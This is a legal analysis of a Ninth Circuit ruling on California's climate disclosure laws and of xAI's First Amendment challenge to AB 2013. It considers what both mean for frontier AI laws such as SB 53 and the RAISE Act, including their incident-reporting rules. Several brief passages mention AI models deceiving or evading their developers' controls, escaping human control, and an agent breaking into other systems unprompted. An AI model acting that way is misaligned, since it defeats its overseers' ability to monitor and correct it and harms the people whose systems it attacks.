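Newsom signed both laws on 7 October 2023, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Senator Scott Wiener, who went on to write SB 1047 and SB 53, wrote SB 253. It requires companies that do business in California and have annual revenue of more than $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the three categories:

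- Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls directly.
- Scope 2 emissions come from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling the company buys.
- Scope 3 emissions come from other sources the company does not own or control, such as its suppliers and customers.

The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November 2026, the day after the ruling, and Scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027. Penalties can reach $500,000 per reporting year, according to Holland & Knight's *Proceed With Caution* (2026).

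Senator Henry Stern's SB 261 applies to companies with revenue above $500 million, the same figure SB 53 uses for large frontier developers. Every two years, a company must publish a report on its climate-related financial risks and the measures it has adopted in response. The risks include physical risks, such as storm damage, and transition risks, which arise as laws and markets change to reduce emissions. Companies must base the report on a framework from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, as National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) notes. The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

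The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024. In its opening brief on appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that SB 253's disclosures did not concern a product or service on offer and were neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. It also argued that investors' "curiosity" could not justify compelled speech, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). A similar argument defeated Vermont's milk labels in the Second Circuit. California answered that the risk reports were uncontroversial because they did not force companies to give an opinion on climate change.

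Judge Otis Wright, a federal trial judge in Los Angeles, refused to block either law in August 2025, finding that both regulated commercial speech. That November, in a short, unexplained order, the Ninth Circuit (2025) stopped California from enforcing SB 261 during the appeal, but not SB 253. At the January 2026 hearing, the judges explored how to distinguish standardized data from narrative that depends on judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). Their final ruling divided the two laws in much the same way as the November order.

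### Three disclosures, two tests

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for a majority of two. She classified the three disclosures as follows.

| Disclosure | Kind of speech | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Survives |
| Scope 3 emissions | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Fails |
| Climate-related financial risk report | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Fails |

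Scope 1 and 2 figures counted as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and bear on investment. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes Nguyen's comparison of the figures to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal lower returns. She also stressed that no company had to accept blame for its emissions, attach moral significance to them or endorse California's climate policy.

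Nguyen took a broader view of commercial speech than the one in *X Corp.*, where Judge Smith's examples concerned information that customers receive about a deal. She also counted information for investors. But she applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient Zauderer review was available, so California had to show that its law would have some benefit.

The majority credited California's evidence from studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. It also accepted that investors lacked accurate data and that California had a substantial interest in getting it to them. It rejected the Chamber's arguments that California should have limited the law to publicly traded companies or produced its own emissions estimates.

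Summaries of the ruling disagree about whether the court accepted California's third justification, preventing companies from misleading the public about how green they are. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* lists it among the interests the court accepted, but Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight report that the court rejected it for lack of evidence. According to Morrison Foerster, the court reasoned that the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people, and that a company that uses green branding while lobbying against climate laws is not necessarily misleading anyone. California would face a similar problem if it defended SB 53 as a way to prevent deceptive safety claims without giving examples of them.

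The Scope 3 requirement failed because the majority considered the figures, which describe what other businesses and customers do, too loosely connected to the reporting company's operations and investments to be commercial speech. The majority also found the requirement badly tailored, even assuming that California's interests were compelling. A company would have to collect the data from its suppliers and contractors or rely on industry averages, and neither method was accurate enough to justify the burden. California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

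The majority found all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional because of the judgments it required. A company had to predict how future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation might affect it, and to assess how climate change should influence its business model. According to WilmerHale, the majority described this as answering "a speculative and contested policy question". Companies also had to list the measures they had adopted. Although this requirement seems factual, Jones Day's *For California Climate Disclosure Laws, Ninth Circuit Draws The Line* (2026) includes those measures among the items the court treated as predictive and normative judgments. The majority did not uphold the descriptive requirement separately.

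### The dissent and the next steps

Judge Mark Bennett, dissenting in part, would have blocked all of SB 253 as well. He reasoned that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The judges split over the Scope 1 and 2 figures but agreed that California should not be able to enforce SB 261.

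All three judges supported the part of the ruling that most threatens risk reports, but only two supported the part that most helps a state defend factual disclosures. If a larger panel or the Supreme Court adopted Bennett's view, a state could no longer defend requiring AI developers to publish safety facts by pointing to those facts' value to investors. It would have to connect the facts to the sale of the model.

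The majority sent one question back to the trial court, which must decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable from the rest of SB 253. If it is not, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could fall too, even though the Ninth Circuit found them likely constitutional. SB 253's severability clause makes that less likely, but the appeals court evidently did not consider it decisive. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Declines To Halt CARB’s Scope 1 And 2 Disclosure Requirements* (2026) stresses that the ruling concerns a preliminary injunction, not a final judgment on either law. Both sides will therefore have another chance to add evidence to the record.

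Any petition for rehearing by the panel or the full Ninth Circuit was due by 23 November 2026, unless the court extended the deadline. Either side could also ask the Supreme Court to take the case. WilmerHale considered further review likely because the judges were divided.

### A frontier AI framework, item by item

Emissions and AI risks differ in several ways, so applying the ruling to frontier AI laws requires inference. The majority's reasons suggest asking whether a required disclosure concerns the developer's own operations or the conduct of third parties, whether it is a fact or a forecast, whether it is neutral or takes a position on a contested policy issue, and whether it bears on a purchase or an investment.

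The following table applies these questions to SB 53's framework and transparency report. The amended RAISE Act covers nearly the same items.

| What the developer publishes | Whose conduct | Fact or forecast | Neutral or contested | Link to a purchase or investment | Closest climate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | Developer's | Fact | Neutral | Strong | Scope 1 and 2 |
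| Security of model weights, internal governance, incident response | Developer's | Fact, where the practice exists | Mostly neutral | Moderate | Scope 1 and 2 |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Developer's and evaluators' | Fact | Neutral | Moderate | Scope 1 and 2 |
| Scores on capability tests | Developer's | Fact | Mostly neutral | Moderate | Scope 1 and 2 |
| Thresholds and mitigations | Mostly developer's | Practice based on forecasts | Partly contested | Moderate | Between Scope 1 and SB 261 |
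| Management of risks from in-house use | Developer's | Practice based on forecasts | Partly contested | Moderate | Between Scope 1 and SB 261 |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Developer's and users' | Mostly forecast | Contested | Weak | SB 261 |
| Justification for changing the framework | Developer's | Judgment | Depends on the change | Weak | SB 261 |

Mandatory disclosure of the product facts is easier to defend than mandatory disclosure of Scope 1 emissions. The product facts relate directly to a sale, because a customer choosing a model wants to know which languages it supports and what the developer forbids users to do with it. Even a judge who agreed with Bennett might accept a requirement to disclose them.

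Test scores are less like emissions figures than the table suggests. Jones Day describes the Scope 1 and 2 figures as standardized numerical information, and companies that follow the same accounting rules can report tonnes of carbon dioxide in the same way. AI developers choose their own tests and pass marks. A score is still a fact about the developer's model, but a state that wants to rely on *Sanchez* would do better to specify common tests. New York's new AI office could do so by rule, while California would probably need another statute.

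To estimate the danger of misuse in a risk summary, a developer has to predict what strangers will do with its model, much as a company reporting Scope 3 emissions has to estimate what its suppliers and customers do. The comparison is strongest for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot see or control how people use it. It applies least to in-house use, where the developer runs the model on its own computers and its staff supervise it. A duty to describe how a company manages in-house risks is therefore less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a duty to forecast how criminals might use its products, although describing in-house risk management can also involve predictions.

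If the ruling stands, most of the transparency report's factual content would probably survive, but the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments would be at serious risk of being blocked. The thresholds could be upheld or blocked, because each is both an existing practice and a prediction about danger.

### Why a framework resembles an SB 261 report

A developer challenging SB 53 would first argue that the framework it requires resembles SB 261's climate-risk report. SB 261 required a company to assess a future risk, explain what the risk might mean for its strategy and list its responses. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess catastrophic risk, set the thresholds that govern its decisions and describe its mitigations. Both laws prescribe an outline that the company must fill with predictions. Morrison Foerster reports that the majority objected to compelled value judgments "within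 a state-prescribed framework", and a developer could make the same objection to SB 53's ten topics and its definition of catastrophic risk.

The developer could add that SB 261's reports were easier to classify as commercial speech than SB 53's are. SB 261's reports covered threats to a company's finances, which directly concern investors, yet the majority still found them noncommercial. SB 53's reports cover threats to the public. Investors would want to know if a developer's model might cause a disaster that bankrupts the developer, but California did not write the law for them. Their incidental interest is therefore unlikely to make SB 53's reports commercial speech.

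Catastrophic AI risk is also a contested subject. Experts disagree about it, as the legislature's committee acknowledged, and the Trump administration has made opposition to burdensome state AI laws part of its policy. A developer that thinks talk of catastrophe is exaggerated and encourages bad regulation would still have to discuss the subject.

Finally, the developer would point to a lack of evidence. The studies of Scope 1 and 2 reporting could measure emissions after a disclosure duty took effect, but researchers cannot do the same for an AI catastrophe that has not happened. California could instead measure whether developers test more or fix more weaknesses when they have to publish, but SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, leaving little time to gather results. Even for the duties that get intermediate scrutiny, California would need some evidence of this sort or a convincing account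 of who needs the information and why.

### Why a court might treat it as a product warning instead

California's best reply is that SB 53 covers the harm a company's product might do to others, while SB 261 covered risks to the company itself, including the laws legislators might pass and how customers might react. Manufacturers have long had to warn people about dangers in their products, and Nguyen used product warnings as her model for commercial speech. The Chamber's objection that emissions figures did not concern anything for sale would fail against a report on a frontier model that the developer is about to sell.

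A developer can also check more of the basis for its forecast than a manufacturer can, since no experiment today can show what climate law will look like in 2040. The developer can give a model biology questions and compare its answers with an expert's. The result describes what the model can do now, and the prediction requires a fairly small inference from it. A drug company makes a similar inference when it uses trial results to write a warning about side effects.

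California could also argue that SB 53 does not require companies to explain how AI risk should influence their business models. Companies choose their own thresholds and do not have to endorse the state's policy. But this argument is limited because a threshold commits a developer to a view of when a model needs more protection, which in practice affects when the company releases products and how much it spends on them. Managing a product's risk is harder to distinguish from business planning when the risk comes from a company's main product than when it is one known side effect of a drug.

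SB 261's reports contained opinions and concerned a politically contested subject, so *Sanchez*, like *X Corp.*, does not settle whether opinions alone make a report noncommercial. California's argument that AI risk is a technical question is strongest for weapons and cyberattacks, for which tests exist, and weakest for the risk that a model escapes human control, because experts disagree even about what to measure.

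Real incidents would help California with only part of this. A confirmed case of an AI agent breaking into another company's systems without instructions would help show that the harm is more than hypothetical, as *NIFLA* requires, because SB 53 expressly covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It would show that such attacks can happen, but not that they could cause more than $1 billion in damage. The lawsuit against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting is weaker evidence. Its claims are still allegations, and the attack was far below SB 53's threshold and did not involve the kinds of weapon the law lists.

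However, a prediction about a danger is still a prediction, even when there is evidence that the danger is real. Climate change is well documented, but the majority still called SB 261's question speculative because each company had to predict how climate change would affect it. By the same reasoning, a developer's estimate of the chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe would remain a forecast even after a year of serious incidents. Those incidents would strengthen the state's claim to a compelling interest, which matters under strict scrutiny, but they would be less likely to lead a court to apply a more lenient test.

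### Regulation as the less restrictive alternative

According to the summaries of the ruling, the majority named these less restrictive alternatives to the disclosures that failed strict scrutiny:

- for Scope 3 emissions, voluntary reporting and estimates produced by the state;
- for SB 261's aim of informing investors, incentives or encouragement for voluntary disclosure;
- for SB 261's aim of reducing emissions, measures such as regulating emissions directly.

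The last alternative, which comes from Morrison Foerster's account, is awkward for California because the state considered regulating frontier models directly and decided against it. A developer challenging SB 53's risk summaries could cite SB 1047, which both houses passed, as proof that California had a way to protect the public without requiring developers to write about catastrophic risk.

"Less restrictive" here refers to the burden on speech, not to cost. Most developers would rather publish a document than risk a court order stopping a release, and the trade groups that fought SB 1047 treated disclosure as the lighter option. Under the First Amendment, however, disclosure can be the more restrictive option, because a duty to run a test does not compel speech. The reliance on disclosure was a concession that made SB 53 acceptable to much of the industry, but it could become an argument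 against the law.

Which alternative would most weaken California's defense depends on how the state describes its purpose. If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, a challenger will propose direct regulation. If it is to inform the public, the challenger will propose voluntary disclosure and point out that the leading developers already publish safety documents. Voluntary disclosure did not defeat the Scope 1 and 2 requirement, even though some companies were already reporting their emissions. Holland & Knight notes that in the first year California lets companies that already had the data submit reports they had prepared for voluntary initiatives. But that requirement faced only intermediate scrutiny, and under strict scrutiny the overlap between voluntary and required disclosure would count against the state.

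California has two good answers. One is that some of SB 1047's duties would also have restricted speech. A company cannot easily argue both that publishing model weights is protected expression and that banning their release is the less speech-restrictive option. This answer applies to the release ban and, to some extent, to rules on what models may say, but not to duties to test a model, secure its weights or keep an off switch.

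The other answer is that California does not yet know what to require. Regulators have long measured emissions and can limit them, but nobody has an equivalent limit for a model's ability to help build a weapon. The experts Newsom convened recommended transparency partly because developers know much more than the government does. On this view, the state needs disclosure before it can regulate, so regulation cannot replace disclosure. That seems right for thresholds, where a state rule written in 2025 might already be out of date. It is less persuasive for basic testing, which the leading developers already do and which the legislature was willing to require in 2024.

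New York could also combine direct regulation with disclosure. If it adopted the "kill switch" requirement that Governor Hochul has mentioned, it could argue that it regulates directly where it knows how and requires disclosure only for the rest. A challenger would reply that the kill switch makes disclosure unnecessary. New York would then need evidence that a kill switch requirement does not give officials and the public the information they need before something goes wrong.

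## xAI v. Bonta: the first free speech test of an AI disclosure law

The social media and climate rulings bear on frontier AI laws only by analogy. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's AI company is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish information about the data used to train their models. The law doesn't address catastrophic risk, and its disclosures are simpler than those in SB 53. But the Ninth Circuit, which heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026, will probably have to decide whether a developer's account of its own model is commercial speech, and much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act depends on the answer.

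### What AB 2013 requires

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The law has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it reaches far more companies than SB 53. The court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* lists twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

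- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material.
- **Contents:** the number and types of data points, and whether the developer used personal information, aggregate consumer information or synthetic (machine-generated) data.
- **Dates:** when the developer collected the data and first used it.
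- **Purpose:** how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why.

Only the topics under "purpose" require explanation. The rest are facts that a developer can look up or estimate, and the developer can give the number of data points as a range.

AB 2013 does not require developers to publish model weights, system architecture or the datasets themselves, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The firm adds that the law has no penalties of its own, so the Attorney General would have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might name a dataset and the period when xAI collected it,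 but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Not having to provide such a list makes the duty lighter for developers, but it also lets them argue that the summaries are of little use.

### What xAI claims

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, calling AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Trade secrets are its main concern. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) spends about eight pages arguing that forced publication takes the company's property without compensation, and about four on free speech. It also claims that the law is too vague to follow.

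These claims are separate from the speech claim, because a fact can be a valuable secret without being controversial, and a state can violate the First Amendment by making a company repeat something everyone knows. The trade secret claim would be less useful against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

xAI argues that AB 2013 is subject to strict scrutiny under the First Amendment because it dictates the content of what the company must publish and favors a viewpoint. As evidence of the viewpoint, xAI cites a legislative analysis that referred to "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and infers that California wanted to influence what models say by exposing the data behind them. xAI also argues that the law would fail any level of scrutiny, on the grounds that consumers care how a model performs and only competitors would study its datasets.

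xAI challenges the law under the First Amendment only as California applies it to xAI. It therefore avoids the demanding test that *Moody* set for facial challenges. A victory would directly protect only xAI, but other developers could rely on the reasoning.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in the Central District of California, denied a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. But he accepted that xAI could sue before the state enforced the law against it, because the state would not rule out enforcing it, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. On that reasoning, a large developer could probably challenge SB 53 without waiting for the Attorney General to enforce it.

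As Sokhansanj and Arnold read his order, Bernal treated strict scrutiny as the default for a duty to publish, unless the required speech is commercial. He found that the summaries probably are commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit had already classified some disclosures that way even though they proposed no sale, because they informed people about an actual or potential transaction. In Bernal's view, the summaries do the same by helping people decide whether to use a model, or rely on its answers, instead of a competitor's.

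Bernal rejected the claim about bias because the phrase xAI quoted came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from a legislator or the statute. He saw nothing political in the fact that someone who wants a model for medical questions may want to know whether it was trained on medical data. He accepted that some people would use the summaries to avoid models they suspect of political bias, but thought consumers were entitled to do so.

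Bernal then had to choose which test for commercial speech to use. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy most of *Zauderer* review. But the Supreme Court has made limited use of *Zauderer* outside rules on misleading advertising, and AB 2013 does not concern advertising. He therefore applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter test.

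Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he thought later evidence might show that the summaries have little value for important decisions, or that California had required more than it needed to. He noted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial state interest, but that California might yet show it had other aims. He could not decide these questions on the evidence he had.

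Bernal concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but had not shown it was likely to. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". California won because xAI's evidence was thin, and better evidence could change the result even if the Ninth Circuit affirms Bernal's order.

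### How far Zauderer reaches

Bernal's refusal to apply Zauderer helped xAI, but it is the most doubtful part of his reasoning. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld Berkeley's cell phone warning even though the city was not trying to correct deceptive advertising. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), in a brief supporting California, quotes the court's statement that it had "squarely address[ed]" whether Zauderer applies without that aim. The court held that it does, and federal trial judges in California must follow Ninth Circuit holdings unless a higher authority has displaced them.

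Bernal relied on *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld disclosures that federal law requires in advertisements for debt relief. The Court applied *Zauderer* because the rule was aimed at misleading advertisements and because it required disclosure instead of limiting what advertisers could say. AB 2013 also requires disclosure but is not aimed at misleading advertisements. The Court did not decide in *Milavetz* whether either feature alone would be enough, so the case seems too weak a reason to depart from the Ninth Circuit's answer.

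Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three positions in the wider dispute:

- **Broad view:** Zauderer governs laws that compel commercial speech and *Central Hudson* governs laws that restrict it. A state can require uncontroversial facts for many reasons, and courts have applied Zauderer to country-of-origin labels on meat and to a federal rule requiring companies to explain share buybacks.
- **Exception view:** Zauderer is an exception to *Central Hudson*. A disclosure that does not qualify for the exception may still survive the stricter test.
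- **Deception-only view:** Zauderer covers only disclosures that address misleading or deceptive commercial speech. Some judges and many business challengers take this view, but it remains a minority position.

According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI argues on appeal that *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that prevent deception, since the Supreme Court has never applied it outside misleading advertising. The group replies that in *Moody* the Court did not question lower courts' use of *Zauderer* for laws requiring platforms to explain their moderation decisions. But the Court was telling those courts how to analyze the laws, and nobody had asked it to decide how far *Zauderer* applies.

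Under the deception-only view, Zauderer would cover almost nothing in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because neither law's disclosures exist to correct advertisements. The change would matter most for simple items such as release dates, restrictions on use and test scores. These are strong candidates for Zauderer review, and without it a state would need evidence that each one does some good. The change would matter less for the catastrophic-risk summaries, because a court might well find them too speculative or controversial for Zauderer anyway. New York's law is at less risk for now, since the Second Circuit has long taken the broad view, but a Supreme Court ruling would apply there too.

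### The arguments on appeal

xAI's opening brief, filed in May 2026, called Bernal's ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarizes one of its main arguments. xAI says that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had asserted, that Bernal recognized this was not enough, and that he nevertheless ruled for the state by speculating that it might justify the law later.

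This argument has some force. Bernal wrote that "the State must establish" that its law satisfies *Central Hudson*, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that each side bears the same burden at the preliminary injunction stage as at trial. If California's evidence was insufficient, the uncertainty should arguably have counted against it. The state's best answer is that it relied on an interest in helping people choose between products, which goes beyond curiosity, and that Bernal found this interest plausible.

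Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describes xAI's other arguments, though as an opponent. xAI contends that commercial speech is only speech that does no more than propose a transaction. The group points out that the Supreme Court decision xAI quotes says commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. xAI also says it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The group replies that drug makers have no such motive to list side effects, and courts still treat those warnings as commercial. That reply is persuasive for product warnings, but the Ninth Circuit did count the lack of an economic motive against California in *X Corp.*

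xAI compares AB 2013 to the reports in *X Corp.*, pointing to the topics that require a developer to explain the purpose of its datasets and of any data cleaning. The group answers that nobody disputes why developers clean data. That is too quick. A developer that removed political or religious material from its data might have to explain an editorial choice, and in *X Corp.* the court distinguished a company's policies from its reasons for them. Even so, this is a problem with a small part of AB 2013, and a court could object to the explanations while allowing the facts.

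California told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Stated that broadly, the interest sounds close to transparency for its own sake. Friend-of-the-court briefs gave more concrete reasons. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, argued that businesses need to know whether a model could expose them to copyright or privacy claims, and that parents would want to know whether a chatbot's training data included child abuse images. The group also answered xAI's complaint about bias with an example that has nothing to do with politics. A traffic model trained only on weekday commutes would predict weekend traffic badly, which is a defect in the product.

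The group compares the summaries to a list of ingredients. It reports that xAI's lawyers made a similar comparison at the February hearing when they argued that the data was a trade secret, though a secret recipe differs from the ingredient list on a package.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a free speech organization, also supported California. According to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its brief argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote the flow of accurate information about commercial products, and that xAI had not shown an undue burden on its speech. A state defending a frontier AI law could use the first argument for safety test results, but would have more trouble using it for forecasts, because nobody can yet check whether they are accurate.

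In another brief, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and a group of AI researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their warning that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data and a high score may reflect memorization instead of ability.

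xAI has also taken its case to the Supreme Court indirectly. In March 2026 it filed a brief in a pharmaceutical case, apparently the challenge to the Ninth Circuit's drug-price ruling, on which Bernal had relied. There xAI (2026) told the justices that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning undermined companies' constitutional rights, and quoted *NIFLA*'s warning against creating new categories of less protected speech.

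*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit judges who heard xAI's appeal appeared skeptical of its request. They cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The climate ruling, then nine days old, helps California because the court allowed a duty to report facts but blocked duties to report forecasts, and most of AB 2013 requires facts. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, and Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

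### What carries over to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Sokhansanj and Arnold give legislators three pieces of drafting advice, and AB 2013 follows all three more closely than the frontier AI laws do.

| Advice | AB 2013 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for facts, not judgments | Mostly facts, with some explanations of purpose | Product facts and practices, but also forecasts and judgments about risk |
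| Tie the disclosure to the product and help users evaluate it | Every topic concerns the data behind a system people can use | The report on each model does; much of the framework concerns how the company manages risk |
| Do not impose the state's framing of contested issues | Requires no statement about bias | Defines catastrophic risk and requires large developers to address it |

They argue that a duty to name the sources of training data is easier to defend than a duty to assess whether the data is biased, because the assessment calls for interpretation. A catastrophic-risk summary is closer to the bias assessment. They also suggest that judges may be warier of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of disclosures that explain how it works, though they stress that this is not a formal rule. AB 2013 makes xAI explain how it built Grok, while SB 53 could require a developer to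 tell the public that its model might help someone build a weapon.

Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech mainly because they help people compare models. That reasoning would also cover the product facts in SB 53's transparency report and some risk information. For example, a business that lets a model operate its computer systems has good reason to ask whether the model evaded its developer's controls during testing. The reasoning applies less well to the risk that a model will help other people make pathogens, because few customers choose a model on that basis.

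A state defending a frontier AI law therefore faces a trade-off that matters less for AB 2013. Justifying a disclosure as a way to help consumers choose ties it to a sale, but challengers can then say the state is only satisfying curiosity. Preventing mass deaths is a much weightier interest, which no court would call curiosity. But the more California relies on public safety to justify SB 53, the less the law's disclosures look like information for customers, and the easier it becomes to argue for strict scrutiny.

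California would also have trouble answering a viewpoint claim against SB 53 the way it answered xAI's. Bernal could dismiss the remark about biased data because it came from an outside supporter, but the concern about catastrophic risk appears in SB 53's own findings and definitions, so California could not attribute it to someone else. That does not prove the law favors a viewpoint, since a developer may write that the risk is small.

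A win for California in the Ninth Circuit would not settle whether the First Amendment allows states to require frontier AI frameworks. The court could affirm simply because xAI has not yet proved its case. It could also follow the climate ruling and apply intermediate scrutiny without deciding how far Zauderer reaches. Even if the court fully endorsed applying Zauderer to AB 2013, California would still have to show that a risk summary is commercial, factual and uncontroversial.

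A loss could do much more damage, depending on the court's reasons. If the judges held that speech is commercial only when it proposes a sale, most of SB 53 would face strict scrutiny, as would any similar federal duty. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that House members have introduced a bill directing the Federal Trade Commission to set transparency rules for training data. Such a narrow definition of commercial speech seems unlikely, because it would conflict with the climate ruling.

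If the judges instead held that consumer curiosity could not justify the summaries, SB 53 would be safer because it has a different purpose. They could also accept xAI's distinction between a duty to publish directly and the drug-price law, under which companies report to an agency. That would threaten SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports more than its confidential filings. Whatever the judges' reason for ruling against the law, a developer could argue that a state barred from requiring a list of data sources also cannot require a forecast of catastrophe.

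xAI has so far complied with both California laws while fighting one of them. It has posted a training data summary, and it published a frontier AI framework dated 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. It may object less to SB 53 because that law lets it redact trade secrets and choose its own thresholds. If it wins its appeal on free speech grounds, it will have a stronger case for withdrawing the framework as well.

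## Incident reports, confidential filings and whistleblower protection

In its appeal, xAI distinguishes between publishing information and reporting it to an agency. Under the frontier AI laws, developers send incident reports and some risk summaries only to state officials, and SB 53's whistleblower rules cover what a company's staff may tell the government and each other. Because these duties don't require publication, they might survive even if the requirement to publish safety frameworks does not.

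### What developers must report

In SB 1047, the California Legislature defined incidents broadly enough to include events that hurt nobody. An incident was reportable if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways: a model acted autonomously without a user's request, its weights escaped or someone stole or misused them, important controls failed, or someone used the model without authorization to cause critical harm.

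SB 53 replaced this with a narrower list. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

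The New York State Senate's amendment, *S. 8828*, copies this definition. Only the item on deception covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, neither state would require a report.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours from learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
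| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate rule | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as SB 53 |
| Usual recipient | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Public records requests | No express exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Later publication | None required | Yearly anonymized report to the governor and legislature, from 2027 | Same, from 2028 |
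| Equivalent federal report | Not accepted | Accepted | Accepted, with a copy to the state |

The federal option is available only after the state agency designates a federal law or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent. A developer can then choose to follow that standard, but violating it also violates the state law. The option makes the duty less burdensome by sparing developers from reporting the same event twice. But California would accept a federal report that it might never see, so a challenger could ask why the state needs its own.

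Both states also require large developers to file confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house. Under SB 53, a developer must send these to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. In New York, that state's office must agree to any other schedule. California limits access to officials with a specific need to know. Its officials may pass incident reports to other agencies, the governor and the legislature, while New York's officials may also pass on the in-house summaries.

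New York's confidentiality clause seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts in-house summaries that developers file under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, though a developer worried about leaks might want the office to confirm that reading.

### When the regulator is the only reader

The clearest precedent for confidential reports is the D.C. Circuit's *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011). Investment managers with at least $100 million in securities must report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter. The SEC publishes the reports unless it grants an exemption or confidential treatment, and a manager seeking confidentiality must describe its investment strategy and explain how disclosure would hurt it. A hedge fund challenged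 these requirements as compelled speech. The court rejected the challenge because the SEC was the fund's "only audience" and the law was not aimed at suppressing ideas or manipulating public debate. The court compared the filing to a tax return and applied a test close to rational basis review.

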